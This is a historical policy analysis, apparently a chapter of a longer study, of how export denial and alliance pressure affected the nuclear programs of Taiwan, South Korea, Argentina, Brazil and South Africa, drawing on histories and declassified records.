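Taiwan began from a stronger technical position than South Korea. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Taiwan's government planned a nuclear weapons option, and in 1969 it bought a 40-megawatt heavy-water research reactor from Canada, the kind that Canada later refused to sell South Korea. The reactor started up in 1973. It was the same type as the one that produced the plutonium for India's test, and could make enough for at least one bomb a year. But Taiwan, like South Korea, had no way to separate the plutonium.

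Taiwan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German company, and the United States objected in both Bonn and Taipei. Miller cites an American embassy cable of November 1973 reporting that Taiwan's foreign minister had reaffirmed the decision not to acquire one. But Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which ran a reactor, went on equipping a small reprocessing laboratory, partly with French help. The United States had to intervene three more times.

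| Period | What the United States objected to | What Taiwan did | What Taiwan kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | Purchase of a reprocessing plant | Dropped the purchase | The reactor and a small reprocessing laboratory |
| 1976–77 | Work at the laboratory | Promised to stop, dismantled the laboratory and shut the reactor for a time | The reactor and its scientists |
| 1978 | Suspected enrichment research | Renewed its promise | The reactor and its scientists |
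| 1987–88 | Construction of new hot cells for separating plutonium | Closed the reactor and ended the program | Power reactors that ran on imported fuel |

American demands in 1976 and 1977 went well beyond a refusal to sell. Inspections had raised suspicions about the laboratory, and in September 1976 Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel or acquire the means to do so. The United States still sent a team to inspect the institute early in 1977, and the Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory, shut down the reactor while the two sides negotiated, and redirect its research.

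Taiwan complied, but it soon had more reason to want a bomb, because the United States recognized the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defense treaty with Taiwan a year later. The United States kept selling Taiwan weapons, and Taiwan still relied on it for the power reactors that supplied about half the island's electricity by the mid-1980s. By 1987 the institute was building new hot cells in breach of its promises.

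American officials knew about them from the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing the CIA for several years. The agency brought him and his family to the United States in January 1988, within days of Chiang's death. U.S. officials confronted the new president, Lee Teng-hui, with what they knew and insisted that he close the reactor, which he did.

David Albright and Andrea Stricker subtitled their 2018 history of the program *Nuclear Weapons On-Demand*. In their account, Taiwan wanted to be able to build weapons within months of an order but had not decided to build any. This hedging helps explain why the earlier promises failed. Taiwan's leaders could give up a laboratory under pressure and still keep the option, as long as they had the reactor and the people who knew how to use its fuel.

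### Separating denial from the threat to security ties

In the South Korean case, the timing doesn't show whether American pressure or the French decision made Seoul give way, because Sneider's warning and the bad news from France arrived in the same week. Choi and Lee think the French decision was the turning point. In their account, Seoul resisted American pressure for more than a year while the French atomic energy commission still seemed ready to deliver, and gave way once it understood that Giscard would not let the plant go ahead. American documents partly support this view. Habib and Lord acknowledged that South Korea's access to other suppliers reduced American leverage. They also reported that the obstacles had sobered officials in the program, and expected that losing the plant would discourage them further.

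Other historians, whose work Choi and Lee summarize, give more weight to the alliance. In June 1975 Park told American journalists that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost the protection of America's. Ford assured him that the troops and the American nuclear weapons in South Korea would stay. In these historians' view, Park traded a program he might never have completed for a firmer guarantee. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, written by two White House aides in July 1975, criticized the State Department for treating the reprocessing plant as unrelated to the defense relationship. The aides were right, since the plant mattered to Park mainly because he doubted that relationship.

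The French delay explains why South Korea dropped that contract, but the alliance better explains why it did not then look for another route to fissile material the way Pakistan did after losing a similar French contract.

Neither explanation depends on the number of years denial added. The earliest date in American estimates for a South Korean bomb was 1980, and Park suspended the program in 1976. In the terms of the first section, he stopped before he could have had a weapon even without denial. If denial prevented the weapon, it did so by making him quit sooner. That seems likely, because he would have found it much harder to give up a plant already under construction. The refusal also weakened support for the program, at least among officials, which is the opposite of what critics of controls predict.

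In Taiwan, export denial mattered only at the beginning. It stopped the purchase of a full-sized reprocessing plant in 1973, which probably caused the longest delay. Taiwan could have used such a plant to separate plutonium in quantity by the late 1970s, but in 1987 it was still building hot cells. Some of that delay was Taiwan's own choice, because a government that wants only the option to build a weapon has no reason to hurry, so the controls cannot be credited with the full decade.

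All the later halts came from pressure on Taiwan itself, over equipment it already had. They show that a protector can make a dependent state give up working facilities, which weakens the case that denial was indispensable. However, the pressure depended on finding the work in time, and in 1988 that required a spy near the top of the institute. American officials also had years to discover the work because Taiwan had only a small laboratory or unfinished hot cells, rather than a stockpile of separated plutonium, which would have left them very little time.

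### Whether the result would hold elsewhere

Both governments relied on the United States for military protection or arms, and for reactors and the loans or fuel that went with them. Their economies also depended on exports to a world market led by the United States, and the political scientist Etel Solingen considers this dependence the main reason they held back. Cleary finds in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that leaders are most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing when they regard ties with Washington as vital and believe that making nuclear fuel would endanger them. Few governments that have seriously sought a bomb since then fit that description, so the two cases are good evidence about American allies but poor evidence about Libya or North Korea.

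South Korea and Taiwan wanted a bomb because they doubted American protection, and the United States stopped them by threatening to withdraw that protection. Even with allies, this works only if the ally believes it will lose the protection if it continues and keep it if it stops. An ally that expects the Americans to leave anyway has little to lose. Taiwan was close to this position after 1979, and it resumed work within a few years.

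The supplier also has to want the same outcome as the protector. Canada agreed with Washington from the start, and the French president, Giscard, had his own reasons to cooperate. If he had sided with his atomic energy commission, Washington would have had to overcome a signed contract, an approved safeguards agreement and a supplier eager to deliver.

### South Korea's debate in 2025 and 2026

The White House aides had also warned Kissinger that stopping the plant would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb. Half a century later the question is open again. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton 2026) lists South Korea, but not Taiwan, among six friends of the United States where a nuclear option is under some public debate. The others are Germany, Japan, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine. Dalton argues that such talk was once easy to dismiss as bargaining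 but has become common enough to take seriously. He attributes it mainly to doubt about whether American alliances will last.

Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* put South Korean public support for nuclear weapons at 60 to 70 percent in 2024, but noted no sign that the government was considering a program. These figures reflect anxiety more than what voters would accept if China imposed trade penalties or the United States imposed sanctions. Dalton points out that in the past decade China punished South Korea by freezing tourism and taking measures against Korean companies, over actions that threatened China much less than a bomb would. He also thinks some allies may wait for the 2028 American election before deciding.

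South Korea has since regained some access to the technology it lost in 1976. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park Robyug, 2025) describes how the country's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States recognized research on pyroprocessing, a method of treating spent fuel, and allowed it to send fuel abroad for reprocessing. In November 2025 the two governments announced in a joint fact sheet that Washington supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The stated purpose is peaceful, as it was in 1975. But a country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant could move toward a weapon much faster than Park Chung-hee could, and suppliers would have little left to withhold.

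Today's demand for a South Korean bomb is only partly a continuation of the demand of the 1970s. Its supporters share Park's doubts about the United States, but they are also responding to North Korea's nuclear arsenal, which did not exist in his time. South Korea is now a rich democracy and a major exporter of reactors, so it has far more to lose from sanctions. The halt of 1976 kept a military dictatorship from acquiring the bomb, and no South Korean government is known to have resumed the weapons program since. But the halt left the country dependent on American protection that it cannot control, and interest in nuclear weapons has risen again as confidence in the United States has fallen.

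## Argentina and Brazil: slow programs and a political settlement

Argentina and Brazil did not depend on American troops for their defense, so the United States could not press them as it had pressed South Korea, and mostly tried to withhold nuclear goods instead. Both countries learned to enrich uranium anyway, but by the end of the 1990s both had accepted full inspections and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment thought withholding goods had probably slowed the two programs until their governments were ready for such commitments. Diplomatic records made public since then support only part of that account.

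### What suppliers sold and what they withheld

In June 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for eight nuclear power plants and the technology to enrich uranium. Brazil was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in February 1976 it signed a safeguards agreement with West Germany and the IAEA. In 1978 the United States persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler 2015). The book records a 2012 conference at which former Argentine and Brazilian officials discussed declassified documents with historians.

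At about the same time, Brazil's armed forces began their own secret effort, which Brazilians came to call the parallel program. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had separate laboratories and budgets. They acquired centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe and small quantities of highly enriched uranium from China. Their main funding came from trading uranium for Iraqi oil.

Argentina wanted to master every step of making nuclear fuel so that no foreign supplier could stop its program. The Carter administration suspended deliveries of low-enriched uranium for a reactor that Argentina had sold to Peru. It also objected to Argentina's buying a third power reactor and a heavy-water plant without accepting full-scope safeguards. In 1979, Argentina still hired a German company for the reactor and a Swiss one for the plant. In 1983, the United States allowed West Germany to send Argentina 143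 tons of American-made heavy water.

*The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't*, by the retired Argentine diplomat Carasales (1999), describes how Argentine negotiators dealt with reluctant suppliers. They told a supplier that if it approved a sale, the IAEA would inspect the item, but if it refused, Argentina would build its own version without inspections. Carasales says this often worked. It would have failed if every supplier had insisted on full-scope safeguards, which they did not agree to do until 1992.

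In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a pilot plant it had kept secret. Officials said the plant was a response to Carter's policy. That explanation was convenient for them, and Argentina had wanted to be self-sufficient long before Carter took office. But the US refusal to sell ordinary reactor fuel gave Argentina a civilian reason to build an enrichment plant, and may therefore have led it to enrich uranium sooner.

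Export controls probably caused some delay in Brazil. Brazil announced in September 1987 that it could enrich uranium, 12 years after signing the German agreement. German engineers would also have needed years to build a plant, so the delay was much shorter than 12 years. But the German technology would have come with safeguards, whereas Brazil developed its own in secret laboratories that international inspectors could not visit.

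### Whether either government decided to build a bomb

Carasales insists that Argentina's nuclear program was always peaceful. He attributes its resistance to treaties and inspections to national pride, anger at rules that favored the nuclear powers, and fear for its commercial secrets. Hymans's history of failed programs, reviewed by Hibbs (2013) in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, describes an exception: Juan Perón, who ruled until 1955, wanted a bomb but trusted an Austrian fraudster named Ronald Richter and got nothing.

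Later Argentine governments claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use for large excavations. The device needed is hard to distinguish from a bomb. Carasales knew of no Argentine project for such an explosion and thought one likely motive for the claim was to be able to respond if Brazil tested a device. Keeping that option open was a form of hedging, even if nobody was planning a weapon.

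There is more reason to suspect Brazil than Argentina of seeking a bomb. Doyle (1999), summarizing a workshop of former officials and scholars in *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*, found little evidence that either country had firmly decided to build nuclear weapons. But he noted that Brazil's nuclear commission had ordered a feasibility study for a bomb in 1967, and that some officers wanted the parallel program to give them the ability to make one. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Air Force had drilled two large shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. The government told Argentina they were for nuclear waste. In 1990 the science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the armed forces had given the new president, Fernando Collor, a 50-page plan for a weapons program.

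Mallea and colleagues nevertheless think that few officers wanted a bomb and that those who did were isolated. A CIA report of October 1983 found no evidence of a Brazilian weapons program. The Navy won the struggle for control of Brazil's nuclear work. According to Spektor's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015), the Navy argued against weapons and wanted nuclear engines for submarines.

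This is good evidence about national policy, but it explains the shafts less well, because drilling them took money and organization as well as enthusiasm. If they were test sites, part of the Air Force was preparing for tests that no Brazilian president is known to have ordered. Montgomery likewise thinks both countries pursued nuclear weapons only to a limited extent because they had no clear reason to go further.

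### From a river dispute to joint inspections

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence since colonial times, and the competition extended to nuclear technology. Each claimed the seat on the IAEA's board reserved for the region's most advanced nuclear country, until the agency arranged for them to take turns. *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales 1995) attributes this rivalry mainly to each country's wish to keep up with the other, and only secondarily to fear of attack.

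The most serious quarrel between Argentina and Brazil in the 1970s was over Itaipu, a hydroelectric dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River, upstream from Argentina. Between 1967 and 1979 Argentine and Brazilian officials tried four times to draft a nuclear agreement. Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, said that nuclear talks could not advance until the two countries had settled the dam dispute. They settled it in October 1979. Seven months later Geisel's successor, General João Figueiredo, made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian head of state since 1935 and signed a nuclear agreement with General Jorge Videla. The agreement provided for joint research on power reactors, exchanges of nuclear materials, and cooperation on uranium prospecting and fuel manufacture.

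The Falklands War, economic trouble and the end of military rule then occupied both governments. Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu before announcing it publicly. The news surprised Brazilian officials, but a diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires studied the plant's electricity supply and concluded that it was too small for enrichment on a significant scale.

Raúl Alfonsín, elected after Argentina's defeat in the Falklands, took office in December 1983. José Sarney became Brazil's civilian president in March 1985. That October, Brazilian military planes twice left their planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu. When the presidents met the next month at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, Alfonsín offered to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney to show that the old dispute was over. They declared their nuclear programs exclusively peaceful. Argentina wanted the declaration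 to mention bilateral safeguards, but Brazil refused and agreed only to a joint working group.

Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. In September he sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium, before Brazil announced it publicly. Alfonsín toured Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó the following April, and in November 1988 Sarney visited Argentina's pilot reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. Ricupero recalled that Brazil's nuclear officials had been hard to persuade while Argentina was ahead, and that catching up made it easier to freeze the competition. If he is right, Brazil's success in getting around denial helped bring about the settlement.

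None of the agreements signed before 1989 mentioned inspections or controls. Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, the next presidents of Argentina and Brazil, added them quickly. In November 1990 they announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material, and a treaty of July 1991 created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it. Doyle describes its principle as "neighbors watching neighbors". In the same treaty, both countries gave up the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. In December 1991 they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that also opened all their nuclear activities to international safeguards.

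ABACC began work in July 1992. In 1994 both countries brought into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### Whether denial bought time for democracy

The main dates fit the claim that denial bought time for democracy better in Brazil than in Argentina:

| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
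| First nuclear agreement between the two countries | May 1980 | May 1980 |
| Announces that it can enrich uranium | November 1983 | September 1987 |
| Civilian president takes office | December 1983 | March 1985 |
| Accepts safeguards on all nuclear activities | December 1991 | December 1991 |

Neither country had a nuclear weapon when civilians took over. An arsenal in the hands of either military government would have made the later settlement much harder. After Argentina's military government lost the 1982 Falklands war to Britain, some officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help secure the islands. An American intelligence estimate that September, quoted by Americas Quarterly (2015), warned that if Argentina built a nuclear device, Brazil might try to get one as quickly as possible.

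It is less clear that export denial kept the generals from having a nuclear weapon. Without a firm decision to build one, there is no expected completion date against which to measure a delay in either country. Lack of money also held back both programs. Argentina planned to build three more power reactors in the 1980s but did not finish the plan, which Carasales blames on the economy and competition from hydroelectric power. Brazil's foreign minister warned in 1984 that budget cuts would leave the country's nuclear program behind Argentina's. Bad management, Hymans's main explanation for slow programs, fits the Perón years better than the later ones, because Argentina's nuclear commission had only three heads over about three decades.

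Civilian rule was not the clear turning point either. Two military governments made the 1980 agreement. In Brazil, the report about the shafts and the 50-page weapons plan both came after 1985, so replacing the generals did not immediately end the military's interest in a bomb. The civilian governments mattered because they later opened secret plants to each other and then to inspectors.

Denial could still have helped by shortening the time in which a government had an uninspected enrichment plant and was free to change its mind about building a weapon. That period lasted about eight years in Argentina and four in Brazil. If the chance of a government deciding to build a weapon was 3 percent a year, the formula in the second section gives a 22 percent chance over eight years and 11 percent over four. If denial is why Brazil learned to enrich uranium four years after Argentina, it roughly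 halved this risk.

The 3 percent figure is invented, and the comparison assumes that Brazil would otherwise have had an uninspected plant in 1983. If Brazil would instead have had a German plant under safeguards, denial may have increased the risk. The plants also started small, and a government that decided to build a bomb would still have needed to enrich enough uranium for one, though this obstacle was shrinking by the time of the settlement. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Brazil's Secret Nuclear Program* (1994) argued that both countries might already be able to make enough material for a bomb comparable to Hiroshima's.

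### How shared resentment helped the two countries cooperate

Denial affected relations between the two countries more clearly than it affected their technical progress. Argentina at first complained to the West German embassy about West Germany's 1975 agreement with Brazil, which seems to support Nye's view that the deal made Argentina feel it had to keep up. But in February 1977, while the United States was trying to stop the deal, the head of Argentina's nuclear commission, Carlos Castro Madero, publicly supported it. A year later the Argentine ambassador to Brazil, Oscar Camilión, defended Brazil's right to a nuclear program free of international safeguards.

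Both governments regarded the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and by staying out together they made it harder for other countries to single out either one. Doyle finds it ironic that this joint resistance grew into nuclear cooperation and eventually led both countries into the system they had opposed. Officials and scientists who had worked together against the suppliers' rules already knew one another when their governments wanted to reassure each other.

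Mallea and colleagues conclude that Argentina and Brazil were able to cooperate because both saw the rules as hostile and had little fear of each other. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), a summary of the same conference, goes further, concluding that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. The organizers noticed that former officials tended to remember the cooperation as smoother than it was, so they confronted the officials with documents from the time. The overflights of Pilcaniyeu show that some suspicion remained.

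If this explanation is right, American export denials unintentionally helped make peace. But Brazil had first proposed a nuclear agreement in 1967, long before the restrictions of the Carter years, and the two countries signed one only after settling the dispute over the dam. That settlement explains the timing better, though resentment of suppliers gave them another reason to cooperate. Their solidarity was also risky, because each was tacitly endorsing the other's claimed right to develop nuclear explosives. If either government had wanted a bomb, this solidarity could have protected its program from outside pressure.

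The small size of the plants also helped keep the peace. Brazilian officials could react calmly to Pilcaniyeu because they knew it could not produce much. Mallea and colleagues leave open how those officials would have reacted to an industrial plant. Denial may deserve some credit if the plants stayed small for lack of imported equipment as well as money.

In August 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, traveled to the capitals of Argentina and Brazil to propose that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the idea, but Argentina liked it and kept raising it in later years. As American officials realized that pressure was not working, they came to support bilateral inspections even if both countries stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

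### Restrictions that suppliers could offer to lift

John Redick's *Nuclear Illusions* (1995), a study for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes how export restrictions made the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programs harder and more expensive, but also strengthened the nationalist belief that advanced countries were victimizing the two nations. In his account, the promise of foreign investment and advanced technology encouraged people in both countries to press for a change of policy.

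This incentive was strongest at the end. According to Doyle, bilateral inspections alone would not have persuaded the United States, Canada and Germany to lift their export controls, and Menem and Collor went to Vienna in December 1991 partly to satisfy those suppliers. Milhollin's claim that the costs of controls led the two countries to give up nuclear weapons fits this last step fairly well but the earlier ones poorly, because the two governments began cooperating while their officials were still angry about the controls and trying to get around them. By 1991 both countries could already enrich uranium, but the suppliers could still offer reactors, technology and better relations in return for inspections.

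## South Africa: an arsenal built under denial, then dismantled

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, whereas Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspections before either had a bomb. Export controls did not prevent the South African arsenal. Any delay they caused had ended about ten years before the government gave up the weapons, although supporters of delay often count the case as a success. The controls may have made the arsenal later or smaller, and a small arsenal may have been easier to abandon.

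### From a pilot plant to six weapons

South Africa's nuclear program began with foreign help. In 1957 the country signed a nuclear agreement with the United States, which led to the purchase of an American research reactor, SAFARI-1, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. The reactor started up in 1965 at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, under international safeguards. Over the next ten years the United States sent about 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to fuel it, according to David Albright's 1994 history for the Institute for Science and International Security.

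Meanwhile the Atomic Energy Board, the government's nuclear research agency, was secretly developing its own way to enrich uranium. The process separated isotopes by weight by spinning uranium gas and hydrogen at high speed inside small fixed tubes. It worked in the laboratory by the end of 1967. In July 1970 the prime minister, John Vorster, announced a pilot plant, which he said was for peaceful purposes. The first stages of this plant, known as the Y-Plant, began running at Valindaba, next to Pelindaba, in 1974, and the whole plant was running by March 1977.

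The minister of mines approved research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for use in mining, and in 1974 Vorster approved the construction of a device and a test site. Participants disagree about when the purpose became military. F.W. de Klerk, the president who later ended the program, dates the change to 1974; Waldo Stumpf, the head of the nuclear agency, to 1977; and Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, to 1978 (Barletta and Ellington, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 1999).

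According to the Wilson Center, South Africa refused to place the Y-Plant under safeguards, and Congress then criticized the continuing American fuel shipments to SAFARI-1. The United States stopped the shipments in 1975 or 1976 (accounts differ) and kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981.

A second dispute concerned a French-built nuclear power station at Koeberg, near Cape Town (Stumpf 1995). South Africa's electricity company had hired the US Department of Energy to enrich uranium for the station. After Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, the American government blocked the uranium's export to France, where a company was to make it into fuel, but still demanded payment for enriching it. In 1984 it let the electricity company sell the uranium, at a substantial loss.

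The weapons work continued through both disputes. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite detected preparations for a test in the Kalahari Desert, and South Africa abandoned the site under American, French and Soviet pressure. The Y-Plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. By November 1979 South Africa had a device with a 55-kilogram uranium core, but it was suitable only for an underground test. Armscor then took over and built five weapons that an aircraft could carry.

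De Klerk became president in September 1989, approved dismantlement in principle that November and gave the written order on 26 February 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. De Klerk told parliament about the former arsenal on 24 March 1993.

### What held the program up

The length of the program depends on what counts as the first weapon:

| Milestone | Date | Years after Vorster's approval |
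|---|---|---|
| Complete device without enriched uranium | Mid-1977 | 3 |
| Device with an enriched uranium core | November 1979 | 5 |
| Weapon that an aircraft could carry | 1982 | 8 |
| Weapon that passed Armscor's safety and reliability tests | August 1987 | 13 |

If the device of November 1979 counts, South Africa was faster than the seven-year average that Hymans found for programs begun before 1970. It took almost twice that long to build a weapon that its makers trusted.

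At first, the supply of enriched uranium limited how quickly South Africa could build a weapon. The Atomic Energy Board had a device complete except for its core in mid-1977, but waited more than two years for enough uranium to make the core. A faster source of uranium could therefore have saved about two years, but no more than that unless the engineers had also built the device sooner. Denial probably caused some of the wait. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the program for the IAEA in 1993, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that South Africa adopted its expensive and inefficient process because no other country would sell it enrichment technology. But a plant bought abroad would also have taken years to build, and it would probably have come with inspectors, as the German technology promised to Brazil did.

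In August 1979 the hydrogen and uranium gas reacted inside the Y-Plant and shut it down. South Africa got no more highly enriched uranium from it until July 1981. A weakness in the home-grown process caused the accident, so the suppliers' refusals may have contributed to this delay too.

From 1982 the main obstacle was the weapon's design. A test with a dummy bomb revealed a serious safety defect, and Kelley found that Armscor completed no usable weapons until 1988. Stumpf describes a steadier pace of just under one device a year, matched to the output of the Y-Plant. Kelley relied partly on memory because the IAEA lost most of its records of the visits, but Albright also found that Armscor made most of the weapons after 1987. Uranium was accumulating while the engineers redesigned the bomb, so a stricter embargo on parts for the enrichment plant would probably not have delayed usable weapons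 in those years.

### Home-made equipment

The Wisconsin Project thinks supply restrictions visibly affected the program. Its *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* reports that inspectors were surprised by how much of the equipment was low-tech. Engineers had adapted simple two-axis machine tools to cut complex three-dimensional parts. Suppliers restricted tungsten, which reflects neutrons back into a bomb's core, so South Africa reportedly found secret sources in Rhodesia, Zambia and Zaire. Albright gives another example from the Y-Plant, where staff could not import a seal for the compressors' rotating shafts and eventually made their own.

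The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online history, argues the opposite, that the program "was not seriously inconvenienced" by American penalties. It notes that the fuel dispute did not delay Koeberg, whose two reactors opened in 1984 and 1985, and that SAFARI-1 kept running at reduced power on South African fuel. This is good evidence that the fuel cutoff did little damage, but it doesn't show how much time engineers lost making parts for the weapons program.

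South Africa also chose a simple weapon, the gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. This design uses a lot of uranium but does not need a nuclear test, which suited a government that wanted to be able to deny having weapons. Under the plan Vorster approved in 1978, the government would keep the bombs secret unless South Africa faced an overwhelming attack. It would then tell Western powers about them privately and, if no help came, announce them or test one. A crude bomb was good enough for this purpose, and NTI lists the choice of simple, low-cost designs among the reasons South Africa succeeded.

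The restrictions that did hurt the weapons program were often international sanctions against apartheid rather than nuclear export controls. Albright found that nuclear controls did not cover most of the machine tools, furnaces and other equipment that South Africa imported for the program. The buyers had to evade the apartheid sanctions instead. Any delay this caused is evidence that sanctions on South Africa as a whole slowed the program, and only partly evidence that nuclear export controls did.

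### Whether denial backfired

Stumpf argues that the American fuel cutoff probably pushed South Africa toward building weapons and deprived the United States of the little leverage it had. He ran the agency that operated SAFARI-1 and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, so he knew the program well but also had a grievance.

South Africa's weapons program began before the United States withheld any fuel, so the cutoff did not start it. South Africa began building the Y-Plant in 1971, and Vorster approved a nuclear device in 1974. By the time of the Koeberg dispute, South Africa had built its first device. The cutoff may have strengthened the case for a nuclear deterrent in 1977 and 1978, but the government was also alarmed by the Cuban troops who had been arriving in Angola since 1975.

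Stumpf is more convincing about leverage. During the crisis over the Kalahari test site, the French foreign minister warned South Africa of "grave consequences", which implied that France might cancel the Koeberg reactors. France could make that threat because it had not yet delivered them. The United States had already stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1, and after it also blocked the fuel for Koeberg, it had little nuclear trade left that it could threaten to cut off.

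Kelley's history suggests another way denial could have backfired. In his account, officials first wanted to enrich uranium to sell it at a higher price. They built their own plant because they could not buy one, then realized it could also supply a bomb. If so, the suppliers' refusal led to an uninspected plant that made the weapons possible, and South Africa comes close to the example critics of controls need.

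A government that only wanted to export reactor fuel could have accepted inspections at the Y-Plant. The Nuclear Weapon Archive argues that the early secrecy and the refusal of safeguards are incompatible with peaceful intent. South Africa may also have wanted to protect a commercial secret, but that does not explain why the same agency was designing nuclear explosives. Other countries' refusal to sell enrichment technology probably affected how South Africa got its enriched uranium more than whether it sought a weapon.

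### Why the arsenal stayed small

Albright's figures for the Y-Plant give some support to the Office of Technology Assessment's conjecture that denial kept the arsenal small. He estimated that the plant produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 percent in its lifetime, enough for seven devices at 55 kilograms each.

In the second half of 1986, South Africa also used the Y-Plant to make low-enriched uranium for Koeberg test fuel, as part of its effort to secure its own fuel supply. If the plant could otherwise have made 60 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, as Albright calculated, South Africa gave up enough of it for roughly half a weapon.

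The government's plans explain the number at least as well. Barletta and Ellington record that a committee recommended seven weapons in July 1979, before South Africa had enough uranium in a single device. In September 1985 President P.W. Botha confirmed seven as the limit, partly because he feared that costs would escalate. The planners presumably knew how little the Y-Plant could produce, so denial may have influenced the plan. But South Africa did not use all the means it had to build more:

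- Preliminary estimates reported by Albright suggest that the uranium in seven gun-type weapons would have been enough for 14 implosion weapons, which squeeze the uranium with explosives and use it more efficiently.
- According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a larger plant built to make fuel for Koeberg could have supplied the Y-Plant with partly enriched uranium and considerably increased its output.
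- Stumpf put the cost of the entire program at less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand had been worth more in the 1980s, but the cost was still a tiny fraction of the defense budget.

A government that wanted dozens of weapons could probably have afforded at least some of this expansion. Denial may have made a large arsenal slower and more expensive to build, but there is little sign that South Africa wanted one.

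The weapons were easier to give up because there were few of them. Technicians started dismantling them in July 1990 and returned the last of the uranium to South Africa's nuclear agency in September 1991. Even so, the IAEA spent 21 months comparing the Y-Plant's records with the material the country declared, and a larger program would have been harder to verify.

Political support for the arsenal was limited too. Stumpf told an audience in Washington that fewer than ten people had an overview of the program. Kelley thinks the armed forces probably saw the weapons as a liability, and they did not object when de Klerk scrapped them. A larger arsenal, with dozens of weapons, trained crews and a place in war plans, might have had more defenders. But the military's indifference probably had more to do with the program's civilian origins, its late deliveries and the weapons' lack of an obvious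 use in Angola than with anything suppliers withheld.

### Why de Klerk dismantled the weapons

The usual explanation for South Africa's disarmament is that the threat disappeared. South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed to a ceasefire in August 1988. In December, a settlement provided for about 50,000 Cuban troops to withdraw and for Namibia, which South Africa had controlled, to become independent. NTI calls the improved security of South Africa's borders pivotal, and Stumpf draws the general lesson that a government may disarm once the threat that led it to build weapons is gone. If they are right, diplomacy and the end of the Cold War removed the reason for the bomb, and nuclear denial had little to do with the decision to disarm.

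This explains the 1989 decision better than the 1985 limit, when the war was still going badly for South Africa. Kelley doubts that a few bombs would have been useful against Cuban troops in open country. He also takes the long halt to fix the safety defect as a sign that the weapons were not vital to the war. But the official strategy was to frighten Western governments into helping, so a bomb could be valuable to Pretoria even if it was useless on the battlefield. Some South African officials told Albright that the strategy had worked, because they believed new activity at the Kalahari site in the late 1980s had led Western governments to press for a Cuban withdrawal.

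A second explanation gives more credit to sanctions. According to Barletta and Ellington, de Klerk told senior advisers soon after taking office that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear weapons program. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that South Africa would probably have kept the program without both better security and the promise of economic benefits. Nuclear denial contributed to this incentive. In September 1988 the government told the IAEA that it was willing to join the treaty if it could sell its uranium under safeguards. Suppliers therefore still had something to offer, as they did with Argentina and Brazil.

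But South Africa had been under sanctions for more than a decade by then. Stumpf says officials saw little point in joining the treaty while apartheid continued, because they believed much of the nuclear pressure was really about apartheid. Giving up the bomb while keeping apartheid would have left the government isolated, so the sanctions became a strong reason to disarm only once it was ready to change its political system. Punishing a government for two policies at once has this drawback, although here the broader sanctions may also have helped to end apartheid.

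Others suspect that the white government did not want a Black-majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. Some American and British officials thought at the time that this was a factor, according to South African History Online, but most participants denied it and the surviving records do not settle the question. The government destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about the program, which is consistent with a wish to keep the technology from its successors but also leaves less evidence of its motives. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* reports de Klerk's denial but calls it doubtful that his security officials shared his reasoning.

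If this motive was important, it is not evidence for nuclear export controls, and it weakens the argument about a small arsenal, because a government afraid of leaving six bombs to its opponents would have been more afraid of leaving them sixty. South Africa would also be a poor model, since few governments expect to hand over power to people they have excluded from it.

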